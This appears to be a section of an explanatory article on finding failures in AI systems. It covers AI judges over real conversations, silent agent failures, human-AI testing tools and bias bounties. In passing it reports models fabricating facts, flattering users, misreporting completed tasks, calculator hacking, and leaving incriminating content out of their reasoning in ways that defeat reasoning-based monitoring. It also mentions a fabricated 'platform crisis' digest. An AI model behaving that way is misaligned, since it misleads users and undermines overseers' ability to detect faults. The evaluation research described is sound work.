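OpenAI continues to develop deployment simulation alongside other methods. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists the method together with monitoring during training and internal use. Developers can also turn failures from real use into new tests, as OpenAI did after it paused internal use of a long-running model.

### What the judges miss

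The 1.3 million conversations excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, API traffic, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A company that builds a customer service bot on the same model would therefore learn little from these forecasts about failures specific to its customers. The hospital would also learn little about its own failures, because its staff dictate into specialised software instead of typing to ChatGPT.

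The simulation can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one example.

A search that starts from mood also needs the user to react. Sheahan reports that judges found some problems the users did not seem to notice, but something in those conversations had still made the mood worse. Such a search would have difficulty detecting the sycophancy in the flawed version of GPT-4o, because people often enjoy flattery, and a user whose bad business plan ChatGPT praises may leave the conversation happier. Deployment simulation does not depend on the user's reaction, so its audit has a better chance of finding this failure, provided that the judge recognises the praise as misplaced.

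Some biases do not appear in any single conversation. Suppose a chatbot advises people on what salary to ask for, and suggests 5% less on average to users who write in a particular dialect. Every suggestion is reasonable on its own, so a judge that reads one conversation at a time would pass them all. To find the bias, the team would have to compare the answers these users get with the answers other users get to similar questions. Removing personal details before the analysis protects users, but it can remove the information needed to tell the groups apart.

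Like any labeller, the judge may share the target model's errors, and in the OpenAI study GPT-5 Thinking judged replies from models in its own series. Comparing the forecast with real use does not reveal shared errors, because the same judge measures both. Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies and the judge recognises half of the cases. The forecast and the rate measured after release would both be 20. To find the missed cases, people would need to check a sample of the replies that the judge passed.

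Several of the categories also depend on the target model's written reasoning. For example, the judge counts a fact as fabricated when the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If a model stops writing down such indications, the measured rate falls even though its behaviour has not improved. This is a practical concern because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

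### A crisis that did not exist

A judge that reads only finished text can also miss a fault in the system that produced it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analysed 22 silent failures in one personal assistant agent, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. A failure counted as silent if all the automated indicators stayed normal while it was happening. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks.

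A nightly job collected notes from many sources and asked a language model to find connections between them. One night, a malformed character in some text from the web cut a request short, and the server returned an error message. A logging function sent that message to the wrong place, and the program stored it as if it were part of the notes. The language model then received a collection of error messages and, as instructed, looked for a theme. It invented a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and wrote a confident analysis of it, which the system sent to the owner as a routine digest.

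Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", because the system turns an internal error into believable false output. The digest was fluent and on topic, so a judge that saw only the digest would have had little reason to question it. A judge that also had the stored error messages could have seen that the analysis had no basis. The most important repair changed one line so that error messages went to a separate channel.

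A person reading the output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures. The owner noticed, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or that an expected message had not arrived. Some failures lasted for weeks, and the longest, a backup that could not write to its disk, lasted 60 days. For 15 of the incidents, Wu examined whether the system's automated audit could have prevented them. It could not have fully prevented any, though it might have given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. In 12 cases, the audit had failed because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system.

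Wu also set up a language model to criticise the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also made mistakes. It looked for a file in the wrong place, and it reported that a complete message had been cut off because it saw only a sample of the text. Wu therefore recommends testing an AI judge by introducing a fault and checking that the judge responds. The same kind of test had already shown that 67 ordinary checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

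These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and Wu classified the failures with help from Claude, which had also helped build the system. The study includes only failures that the tests missed and someone eventually noticed, so it can't show how often tests catch failures or how many failures remain unnoticed.

### Privacy and checks from outside

AI judges that search real conversations read what people wrote in private, sometimes about their health or relationships. OpenAI limited both of its studies to users whose settings allow the company to use their data. For deployment simulation, it automatically removed account identifiers and personal details first and published only totals and comparisons. Sheahan translated and paraphrased the published examples and removed direct quotations.

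These precautions protect users but prevent outsiders from checking the findings against the conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether public data could serve instead. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models for agreeing to have their chats published. The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write the final reply in each, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

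The old WildChat conversations gave better estimates than one might expect. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, these estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. At that level of error, a real rate of 10 could appear as about 24 or about 4. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat and in real use, even though the WildChat users had been talking to models released years before the behaviour appeared.

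An outside auditor usually cannot see a model's reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll also hid it from the judge. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but estimates of how often models concealed their uncertainty became much worse. Estimates from WildChat were also poor for behaviour connected with agents' work, such as misreporting completed tasks, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two messages from the user.

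Public conversations also let researchers compare companies, which do not share their private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of categories. The researchers compared the resulting ranking of 11 models with one from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, which uses invented scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or attempts to escape oversight. The two methods still put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

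Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also affects how models behave when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and excessive compliance, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious ones. The rankings alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

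An OpenAI model judging its competitors' replies may also favour models trained under the same rules as itself. The researchers repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got almost the same ranking. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another laboratory would be a stronger check.

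## What people add when a model can search alone

Helper models can write tests and AI judges can read a million conversations, so involving people in the search needs a justification. The argument for a human-AI team has three premises: that people and models each find failures the other would miss, that a team keeps both kinds of insight when its members work together, and that what people add is worth the time they spend.

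Rong and Unhelkar (2025), in *The Need for Human-AI Collaborative Methods for Conducting Audits*, argue that audits of models in specialised fields are still largely manual and depend on experts to spot errors, which limits how many audits can be done and which problems are found. They propose a research agenda for methods that combine people and AI. Their argument gives experts a good reason to want help from models, but it doesn't answer the company's question of whether models need experts' help.

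### Different blind spots

Rastogi and colleagues built AdaTest++, a new version of AdaTest that gives people more control. Testers can ask the helper model for tests in their own plain words, such as "Write sentences about friendship", or start from ready-made prompts. They can also see all their topics in a tree, with the number of passes and failures in each.

To design those prompts, the researchers watched six experts on algorithmic harm test a sentiment classifier. The experts started with weaknesses they already knew about, such as sarcasm and negation. Those testing a classifier for employee reviews used what they knew about workplaces, and one asked for sentences on behalf of a new hire. The experts also formed hypotheses from single errors. When the classifier rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one expert guessed that it would misread any sentence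 with a happy first half and an unhappy second half.

Six practitioners from a technology company then used the finished tool for half an hour each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier for bias, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. They found an average of 0.83 failures per minute, covering 26 topics.

Some ideas came from the testers' own lives. One had a child's maths textbook nearby and asked the bot simple sums, which proved to be a weak point. Another asked for the best restaurant in Seattle, as they might have asked a search engine. The bot often made up restaurants. A tester of the sentiment classifier suspected that it "would read negativity into the explanation" of any stigmatised situation. That tester asked for sentences explaining a person's criminal history, found eight failures, and then tried the same idea on religion.

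GPT-3 wrote 80% of the failed tests for the classifier and 64% for the bot. The bot also ran on GPT-3, so the model was writing questions that it then answered wrongly. One was about the legal drinking age in Texas, and a person had to notice that the answer was wrong.

This is reasonable evidence that people bring ideas of their own. But nobody ran GPT-3 without a person for comparison, so the study doesn't show how many of the 26 topics it would have reached by itself. Some testers also showed confirmation bias, the habit of collecting evidence for a hypothesis and overlooking evidence against it. One who suspected bias against Mormons asked only for sentences that showed such bias, without checking how the classifier rated neutral sentences about Mormons. Two others didn't save the sums that the bot got right.

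*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gave coding tasks to 45 skilled programmers and five language models. The models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, the programmers alone 18.89%, and programmers working with a model 31.11%. However, the researchers kept only tasks that models almost always failed, and added tedious work to slow down anyone without a model. The results show that people and models can complement each other strongly on such tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

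### Why testers need a "Not Sure" label

AdaTest required people to mark every result as a pass or a fail. AdaTest++ adds a third label, "Not Sure", and puts those tests in a separate folder so the tester can review them together later.

Testers need the label partly because their standard for what counts as an error shifts as they work, which researchers call concept evolution. They start with a rough idea, and borderline cases make it more precise. A tester may therefore label the fortieth test differently than they would have at the start.

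Suppose a nurse checking the hospital recogniser's transcripts starts by failing every one that leaves out an "um" or a repeated word. After 30 notes, the nurse realises that doctors prefer the cleaner text and starts passing such transcripts. The recorded failure rate then drops, although the recogniser hasn't changed. With a third label for doubtful transcripts, the nurse could have set them aside, decided on a rule and applied it to all of them.

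In other cases, the task is unclear. The practitioners testing the bot marked an average of 6.3 tests each as "Not Sure", compared with 1.6 for those testing the classifier. One doubtful case was the sentence "She is a single mother who is working to support her children", which the classifier had rated positive. The testers' instructions didn't settle whether that rating was right. Such a test reveals a gap in the specification, which someone responsible for the system has to fill before anyone can count failures. The "Not Sure" label is less useful when two testers disagree and both are sure.

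### Does the team keep both kinds of insight?

Even if people and models find different things, a team of both can lose some of what each finds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

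Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The teams did better than either partner alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

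Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that had also tested the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers). The authors checked only 30 papers at each automated stage, so some extracted numbers may be wrong. Still, the two analyses reached the same conclusion with almost no studies in common.

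The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not correct for the number of factors they examined. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few to draw a conclusion.

Neither analysis reports separate results for finding failures in AI systems, so applying them here is an inference. Proposing tests is a creative task, while judging whether an output is wrong is a choice between a few options. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams did worse than the better partner alone on decisions (g = −0.27), but showed no significant difference on creative tasks (g = 0.19). The gap between the two types of task was statistically significant. If that pattern holds here, people will help more by suggesting where to look than by reviewing an AI judge's verdicts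 one at a time.

The AdaTest and AdaVision user studies showed only that the tools helped people find failures. To learn whether the people helped the model, the researchers would have had to run the same model with nobody guiding it.

### Anchoring and over-trust

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer or idea one sees. If a helper model first suggests 20 tests on drug names, the hospital's engineers may well add more drug names and never think of alarms. Weaver's effect on which topics people explored may be an example. In the AdaTest++ study, people wrote more of their own tests in the first half of the session and used the ready-made prompts more in the second. Rastogi and colleagues interpreted this as growing skill with the tool, but the testers may also have stopped looking for ideas of their own. An easy precaution is to have everyone write down what they suspect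 before they see any suggestions.

People can also trust a model's verdicts too much and accept them without looking at the evidence, in which case their review adds cost without improving the result. The opposite mistake is also common. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research in which people discounted an AI's advice when it was right. It concludes that on decision tasks where the AI is already stronger, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

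Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts and 900 are correct. A careful reviewer overturns 40 of the 100 wrong verdicts, but also 80 of the 900 correct ones. The number of correct verdicts is now

900 + 40 − 80 = 860

so the review has made the results worse, even though the reviewer caught 40 real mistakes. Reviewing helps only if more than half of the verdicts that the reviewer overturns were wrong. The more accurate the judge, the harder that is to achieve, because there are fewer wrong verdicts to find.

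A team can measure this by having people label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settling the disagreements with better evidence, such as the original recording. If the people are right more often than the judge on some kind of case, they should decide those cases.

### The case for automatic search

Automatic systems now do much of what the AdaTest++ testers did, which is the strongest reason to doubt the first premise. *ProbeLLM* describes a system that searches for a language model's errors, groups them and explains them without human help. The system starts with benchmark questions that the target model gets wrong. A helper model then uses web search and a Python program to write new questions and find their answers.

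The search grows a tree in which every new question develops from an earlier one. At each step, the system chooses between a broad search, which asks for a topic unlike those already covered, and a local search, which changes details of an existing question. To decide which question to build on, it gives each candidate a score:

score = E / N + β · √(log N_parent / N)

N is the number of new questions derived from the candidate, and E is the number of those that the target model got wrong. N_parent is the value of N for the question one level up. As in the bandit searches for unknown unknowns, the first term rewards past success, and the second, weighted by β, rewards options that the search has rarely tried.

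The system then groups the errors and has a model describe each group. The system gives this model typical errors, along with errors at the edge of the group, each paired with a similar question that the target model got right. The pairs help it identify where the failure stops, which the testers who ignored successes could not do.

With GPT-5.2 as the helper model, each test cost less than ten cents on average. At ten cents a test, each failure would cost about 33 cents even if the target model got only three questions in ten wrong. The AdaTest++ practitioners' time cost about $1.20 per failure, assuming a wage of $60 an hour. The comparison is rough because the two systems tested different models on different tasks, but people clearly aren't a cheap source of failures on questions with known answers.

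Better models also make errors that are harder for ordinary testers to recognise. The system found 16 groups of errors for GPT-3.5 and five for GPT-5.2. One of those five concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. A tester with only everyday knowledge would be unlikely to ask about it or recognise a wrong answer.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, extended the method to agents. The system works in three stages.

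1. Establish a failure. A model builds a task from a benchmark, with a working environment, a reference solution and a program that checks the result. The reference solution must pass and doing nothing must fail. A separate session of the model then looks for shortcuts and missing instructions. If the agent fails the finished task, a model explains which action went wrong and what triggered it.

2. Test the explanation. The system builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and stopped before saving its report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. The same agent attempts at least three siblings, and the system counts the error as a general behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of them.

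3. Describe the pattern. The system groups failures by cause and writes a description for each group. A model checks that the description covers every failure in the group and excludes the most similar ones outside it.

Huang and colleagues ran this on 22 combinations of a model and the software that controls it. They collected 1,244 failures and produced 536 descriptions. Two people then judged 30 failures, each paired once with its own description and once with a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. One person accepted the right description in 28 cases and the other in 26, an average of 90.0%. Each rejected the wrong one in 25 cases (83.3%).

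Those are good results for descriptions that a model wrote alone, but the second figure comes from just 30 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 93%. The people also saw only failures that the system had found and grouped, so we can't use their answers to judge the failures it missed.

The sibling tests are perhaps the best argument for automation, because every explanation that reaches them gets the kind of check that the AdaTest++ testers sometimes skipped. Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage before the budget ran out.

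| Did the error recur in the sibling tasks? | Explanations |
|---|---|
| In at least two thirds of them | 20 |
| In some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| In none | 48 |
| Too few siblings tested | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings never recurred. A person or an AI judge reading only the original record could easily have mistaken them for general faults in the agent. But sibling tests always keep the suspected trigger, so they can't show whether the agent would make the same mistake without it.

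### Where human time is worth spending

These systems still depend on people in ways that their headline figures may not show. Both need a definite standard of success. *ProbeLLM* searches only questions with a known answer and leaves open-ended ones to future work, and ProbeAgent needs a program or a model that can check the result. Neither can determine whether the classifier should have rated the sentence about the single mother as positive.

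A model can apply such a standard to many cases once a person has supplied it. Stanford HAI describes IndieLabel, a tool that models one person's opinions on which comments are toxic, extends them to a whole dataset and shows where Perspective API's ratings differ. The person still decides what counts as harm, so another person using the same tool could get a different list of failures.

People can also supply settings that the search would not reach. ProbeAgent started from 14 benchmark tasks, and five of them accounted for about 94% of the groups it found in the main set of runs. ProbeLLM's experiments started from five public benchmarks, although a user can give it other questions. None of these starting points would lead to a nurse dictating beside an alarm. Where a company has records of real use, AI judges can find many such settings without help. People matter more for a ward that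 hasn't started using the system, or for staff who have given up on it.

People also have to check the tests and the judge. In ProbeAgent, one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, built the tasks, reviewed them, explained the failures and judged whether they matched, so its mistakes could pass through every stage. Its reviews did catch many problems, rejecting 638 versions of tasks that had passed when the system ran them. But when the researchers examined 20 of the resulting environments by hand, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format. With an ambiguous format, an agent could fail a task because of a misplaced space.

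*ProbeLLM* has a similar problem. Five annotators agreed with all of the AI judge's verdicts that they checked, but they confirmed the reference answers to only 93.6% of the questions. Faulty reference answers matter more as the target model improves. GPT-5.2 got 29% of its questions wrong, so if about 6% of the reference answers were faulty, as many as a fifth of its apparent errors could be due to them.

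People can look for such faults in a small sample, without overruling the judge case by case, but they need better information than the judge had. As AI judges improve, a reviewer who sees only the same transcript will add less.

Running the automatic tests first also saves reviewers time. Reading all 536 of ProbeAgent's descriptions at five minutes each would take almost 45 hours. Of its 565 groups, 361 contained a single failure, and only 33 had sibling tests showing that the error was a general behaviour. Someone could review those 33 in under three hours, then spend another hour on a random sample of the rest to look for rare but serious failures.

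Models can cheaply write hundreds of variations on a known failure, sort long lists of errors and check answers against a reliable key, and the evidence gives much less reason to have people do these tasks.

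## When a finding counts as a bias that can be corrected

If a team confirms that its model fails more often for some group of people, calling this a bias could mean that the group suffers more errors, that the model treats people differently when only their identity changes, or that the group could get better results than it does. Each claim needs its own evidence, and only the last implies that changing the model would help.

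### Three claims about a group

Suppose the hospital's speech recogniser gets 12% of words wrong for emergency nurses and 5% for everyone else. Emergency notes are full of rare drug names and unfinished sentences, and other people talk over the nurse. If professional transcribers listening to the same recordings get 11% wrong, the gap comes almost entirely from a harder task. The recogniser gets 30% of words wrong for nurses with the affected accent at noisy bedsides. If the transcribers get only 7% of those words wrong, most of the recogniser's errors there are avoidable.

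To learn whether identity itself makes the difference, researchers change it and hold everything else constant. They have tested employers this way for decades by sending out fictitious résumés under different names. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites the largest such study, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The Twitter users who swapped two politicians' faces in a tall image ran a rough version of this test. But the test only works when people can change identity separately from the rest of the input. A nurse's accent is part of the sound that the recogniser has to interpret, so there is no clean way to change the accent alone.

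Showing that a group could get better results requires a model that makes fewer errors on that group from the same inputs.

### A certificate that a group could be served better

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws, and bias bounties reward people for reporting biases. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) designed a bias bounty in which a program checks each submission and repairs the model. A finder submits two functions. The first, g, defines a group by returning 1 for inputs that belong to it and 0 for those that don't. The second, h, is a model that the finder believes does better on that group than the current model, f.

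Both g and h are necessary. The program can use g to find members of the group in data the finder has never seen. If the finder sent in only a list of errors, they could have picked out unlucky cases. Requiring h excludes groups such as blurry photos, on which the current model does badly but no other model could do better.

Write L(f, g) for the average loss of f on members of g, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. The pair (g, h) is a (μ, Δ)-certificate of sub-optimality for f if

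Pr[g(x) = 1] ≥ μ  and  L(f, g) − L(h, g) ≥ Δ

Here μ is the group's share of all cases, and Δ is the improvement within the group. If noisy notes from nurses with the accent are 2% of all recordings, and a new model cuts the error rate on them from 30% to 10%, then μ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.20.

The best possible model, which statisticians call Bayes optimal, makes the best prediction the inputs allow in every case. It therefore has the lowest possible loss on every group at once, so nobody can produce a certificate against it. Under this definition, any model that falls short of it has at least one certificate against it, although people may never find it.

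When the program accepts a certificate, it sends members of g to h and leaves everyone else with f:

f_new(x) = h(x) if g(x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

The effect on the overall error follows by splitting the average into people inside and outside the group, taking μ as the group's exact share:

L(f_new) = μ · L(h, g) + (1 − μ) · L(f, not g)

≤ μ · [L(f, g) − Δ] + (1 − μ) · L(f, not g)

= L(f) − μΔ

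At the hospital, μΔ is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, so the overall error rate falls from 5.5% to 5.1%.

This also limits the number of updates. If every accepted update has μΔ of at least ε, then T updates lower the overall loss by at least Tε. The loss starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so T ≤ 1/ε. With ε = 0.004, there can be at most 250 updates, or 13 if the model starts with an error rate of 5.5%.

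A company can therefore limit its spending in advance by paying finders in proportion to μΔ. At $10,000 for each percentage point of overall error removed, the hospital could never owe more than $55,000. But finders earn very little for findings that affect small groups. Cutting the error rate by 50 percentage points for one person in a thousand pays the same as cutting it by 0.05 points for everyone.

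### Keeping earlier groups from losing out

Each accepted update adds a rule to the front of a list, and each rule pairs a group with a model. The program checks a new case against the rules in order and uses the model for the first group the case belongs to. If the case belongs to none of the groups, the program uses the original model.

When groups overlap, a later update may undo an earlier one. Suppose an update has cut the rate of serious errors to 10% in 1,000 notes from nurses with the accent. A second finder submits a model for 5,000 night-shift notes and cuts their rate from 12% to 8%. The two groups share 500 notes, and the night-shift model makes serious errors in 25% of those. The rate for nurses with the accent rises to 17.5%, although the overall rate has fallen.

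Globus-Harris and colleagues solve this with a repair step. After each update, the program checks whether any earlier version of the whole model did better on a group it had already accepted. If so, it adds a rule that sends the group back to that version. In the example, the rate for nurses with the accent returns to 10%, and the night-shift rate falls further, to 6.5%, because the night-shift model did worst on the 500 shared notes. The new rule points back to an earlier place in the list instead of copying the old model, so the researchers call the result a pointer decision list. Repairs must meet the same threshold as other updates and count towards the same limit.

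The threshold also means that the program ignores small losses. For any group g that it has accepted, with share μ_g, the guarantee is

current loss on g ≤ lowest earlier loss on g + ε / μ_g

With ε = 0.001, a group that makes up half of all cases can lose at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy before the program has to act, while a group that makes up 2% can lose 5 points. The protection is therefore weakest for small minorities, and groups that nobody has submitted have none. In one of the researchers' experiments, which predicted income in Oregon, the error rate for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose significantly when the program added rules for young and middle-aged people.

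Finetuning, another way to repair a model, changes the model for everyone and comes with no such guarantee.

### Checking thousands of submissions on the same data

The program has to estimate μ and Δ from held-out data, and repeated submissions can make those estimates unreliable. A finder who sees the score of every submission can build on the ones that scored well by luck, until the submissions fit only the held-out data.

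To protect the held-out data, the program tells finders only whether it accepted each submission. It accepts a submission when the measured μΔ is at least three quarters of ε, and it stops for good after about 2/ε acceptances. Since nearly every answer is a rejection, finders learn little about the held-out data. U submissions can produce at most about U^(2/ε) different sequences of answers, far fewer than the 2^U that would be possible if acceptances were unlimited. With high probability, every accepted submission then has a true μΔ of at least ε/2, and every rejected one has a true μΔ below ε.

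For this guarantee to fail with a probability of at most δ, the held-out set needs

n ≥ 65 · ln(2U/δ) / ε³

examples. The number of submissions hardly matters, since going from 10,000 to a million raises n by only about 36%. The size of the improvement matters enormously. For ε = 0.004, the value in the hospital example, with 10,000 submissions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 13 billion labelled examples. More refined methods could reduce that roughly sixteenfold, which is still far more than any hospital has. The formula covers the worst case, so a smaller set may work well in practice, but without the guarantee. A hospital with only a handful of submissions would do better to collect fresh recordings from each submitted group.

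The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the held-out ones. This may be false if the bias changes over time, as biases in investment decisions can.

### Two trials with students

In spring 2022, Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the framework with 83 students in 36 teams, in an undergraduate class on ethical algorithm design. Each team worked on prediction tasks with US census data and improved its own copy of a model. The researchers left out the protection against repeated use of the held-out data, so students saw their results on it every time. Teams that combined their own ideas about groups with automated searching did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone.

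One of the most successful teams made 15 accepted updates, including these:

| Update | Group | Share of people | Group's error rate before | Group's error rate after | Overall error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | 52.4% | 28.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| 2 | Women | 47.6% | 27.2% | 16.6% | 17.0% |
| 3 | Non-white people aged 17 to 24 | 5.3% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 17.0% |
| 4 | People over 30 working unpaid in a family business | 0.2% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 16.9% |
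| 15 | People picked out by a classifier trained on the model's errors | 0.09% | 56.0% | 32.0% | 16.7% |

The first two groups together include everybody and account for about 97% of the total improvement. This shows that the starting model was poor, not that it was biased against men or women. The third group also had a valid certificate, even though its error rate was already far below average. A certificate proves that some of a group's errors are avoidable, but it doesn't show whether the group is worse off than others.

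The last update made the largest improvement within any group, 24 percentage points. Because the group's share was 0.0009, the overall error rate fell by only

0.0009 × (0.56 − 0.32) = 0.000216

or about 0.02 percentage points. Among 100,000 people, 90 would belong to the group, and the model would make about 22 fewer errors. The published rates and shares fit a group of just 25 people in the held-out data, with 14 errors before the update and eight after it. Six fewer errors among 25 people is weak evidence when a team has seen the held-out result of every attempt. Nor does the group have a description that another person could use to recognise its members.

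The first two updates also gave men and women separate models. This repair served both groups better, but changing only a person's recorded sex can now change the prediction, which is the different treatment a swap test is meant to detect. That may be harmless in a speech recogniser that adapts to different voices. However, a company might not be allowed to use such a repair in hiring, where US law restricts treating applicants differently by race or sex.

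*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial that followed in 2023, in which 139 students in 45 teams worked on one shared model that predicted people's incomes. The teams submitted 6,914 pairs. Of these, 3,137 came from a single team that automated its search and accidentally blocked the queue for everyone else. The program accepted 20 updates to the shared model, from 11 teams.

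The shared model ended up only slightly more accurate than the best team's own model, with a squared error of 17,010.49 against 17,012.32. It had started out fairly accurate, which left less to find. Excluding the team that flooded the queue, the program accepted 25.8% of the updates that students devised by hand and 13.6% of the automated ones. Students were probably more selective about what they submitted by hand, so the difference doesn't show that people are twice as good at finding groups.

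Many students looked for groups that suffer discrimination. When they defined a group by sex, they chose women 96% of the time, often because they expected women to be paid less. The researchers call the value of this approach debatable. A model can predict a lower-paid group's income accurately by reproducing the pay gap.

### Bounties with human judges

In 2021, Twitter offered a bounty for finding faults in its photo-cropping program, after users had exposed some the year before. It gave entrants the model and its code, allowed them a week and appointed four judges (Twitter, 2021). There were five prizes, from $500 to $3,500 (Tech Brew, 2021).

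The company described the results in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. The winner used a counterfactual method, related to the swap test, to show that the model preferred faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it rarely chose people with white hair in group photos, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* tested for class bias and found that the model favoured expensive objects but also cheap rooms.

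An automatic checker would have had to reject all of these findings. Nobody has recorded which part of each photo a preview should show, so there is no loss to measure and no Δ. Human judges can consider harms of this kind, but they need a way to compare very different entries. Twitter found the scoring rubric the hardest part of the project, because it had to be concrete enough to rank entries and broad enough to cover harms the company hadn't thought of.

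People judging that a system is biased also doesn't fix it by itself. Twitter had begun to phase out the cropping program before the bounty, so we can't learn from the event whether a company would change a product because of what entrants find. AlgorithmWatch, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, objected that the company had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm that users could already test, and that the $7,000 total reward was small.

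*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a survey, found only five bias bounty programmes and five research publications. One organiser, Humane Intelligence, announced a series of ten bounties. The first offered $10,000 in prizes for models that predict which prompts will cause a language model to make errors, such as giving biased answers.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

All error in the certificate is measured against the recorded answers. If those answers are biased, a model can match them perfectly and still harm people, and no finder will be able to prove the harm with a certificate.

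The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra care. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

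The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated cost as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm accurately learned this difference. The problem wasn't visible in average scores, since Black patients were at the 52nd percentile on average and White patients at the 50th. Black patients also had higher average costs because they were sicker, but the gap was smaller than their illnesses would have justified. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

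In a bias bounty, a finder might submit Black patients as g and a model of medical need as h. The program would reject h because it predicts recorded costs less accurately than the current model does. The program could even reward a change that made the bias worse. Suppose care for a group of Black patients should cost $10,000 a year but costs $8,000 because they struggle to get appointments. If the current model predicts $9,000, the program would accept a model that predicts $8,000 because it matches the recorded cost, and these patients would be less likely to get help.

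Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which measure health more directly than costs do. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review. More data of the same kind would only have improved the algorithm's cost predictions, so the remedy was to change what it predicted. Retraining it on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%, according to HealthExec.

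Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a way to tell which remedy a dataset needs. Their measure, AEquity, estimates how much data a model would need to learn the patterns in each group. If two groups with the same label differ greatly on this measure, the label may mean different things for them. In a sample of 1,024 patients, Black and White patients with high total costs differed by 0.47 on the measure's logarithmic scale, while those with many chronic conditions did not differ significantly. This suggested that chronic conditions were the better label. But the method can only compare labels that someone has proposed and has data for, and two groups can get similar results under a label that is wrong for both.

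In a related criticism, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that an official audit may certify an unfair policy if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and which stand-in measures they used. At a health system, such a record would at least have shown that somebody had decided to use cost as a measure of need.

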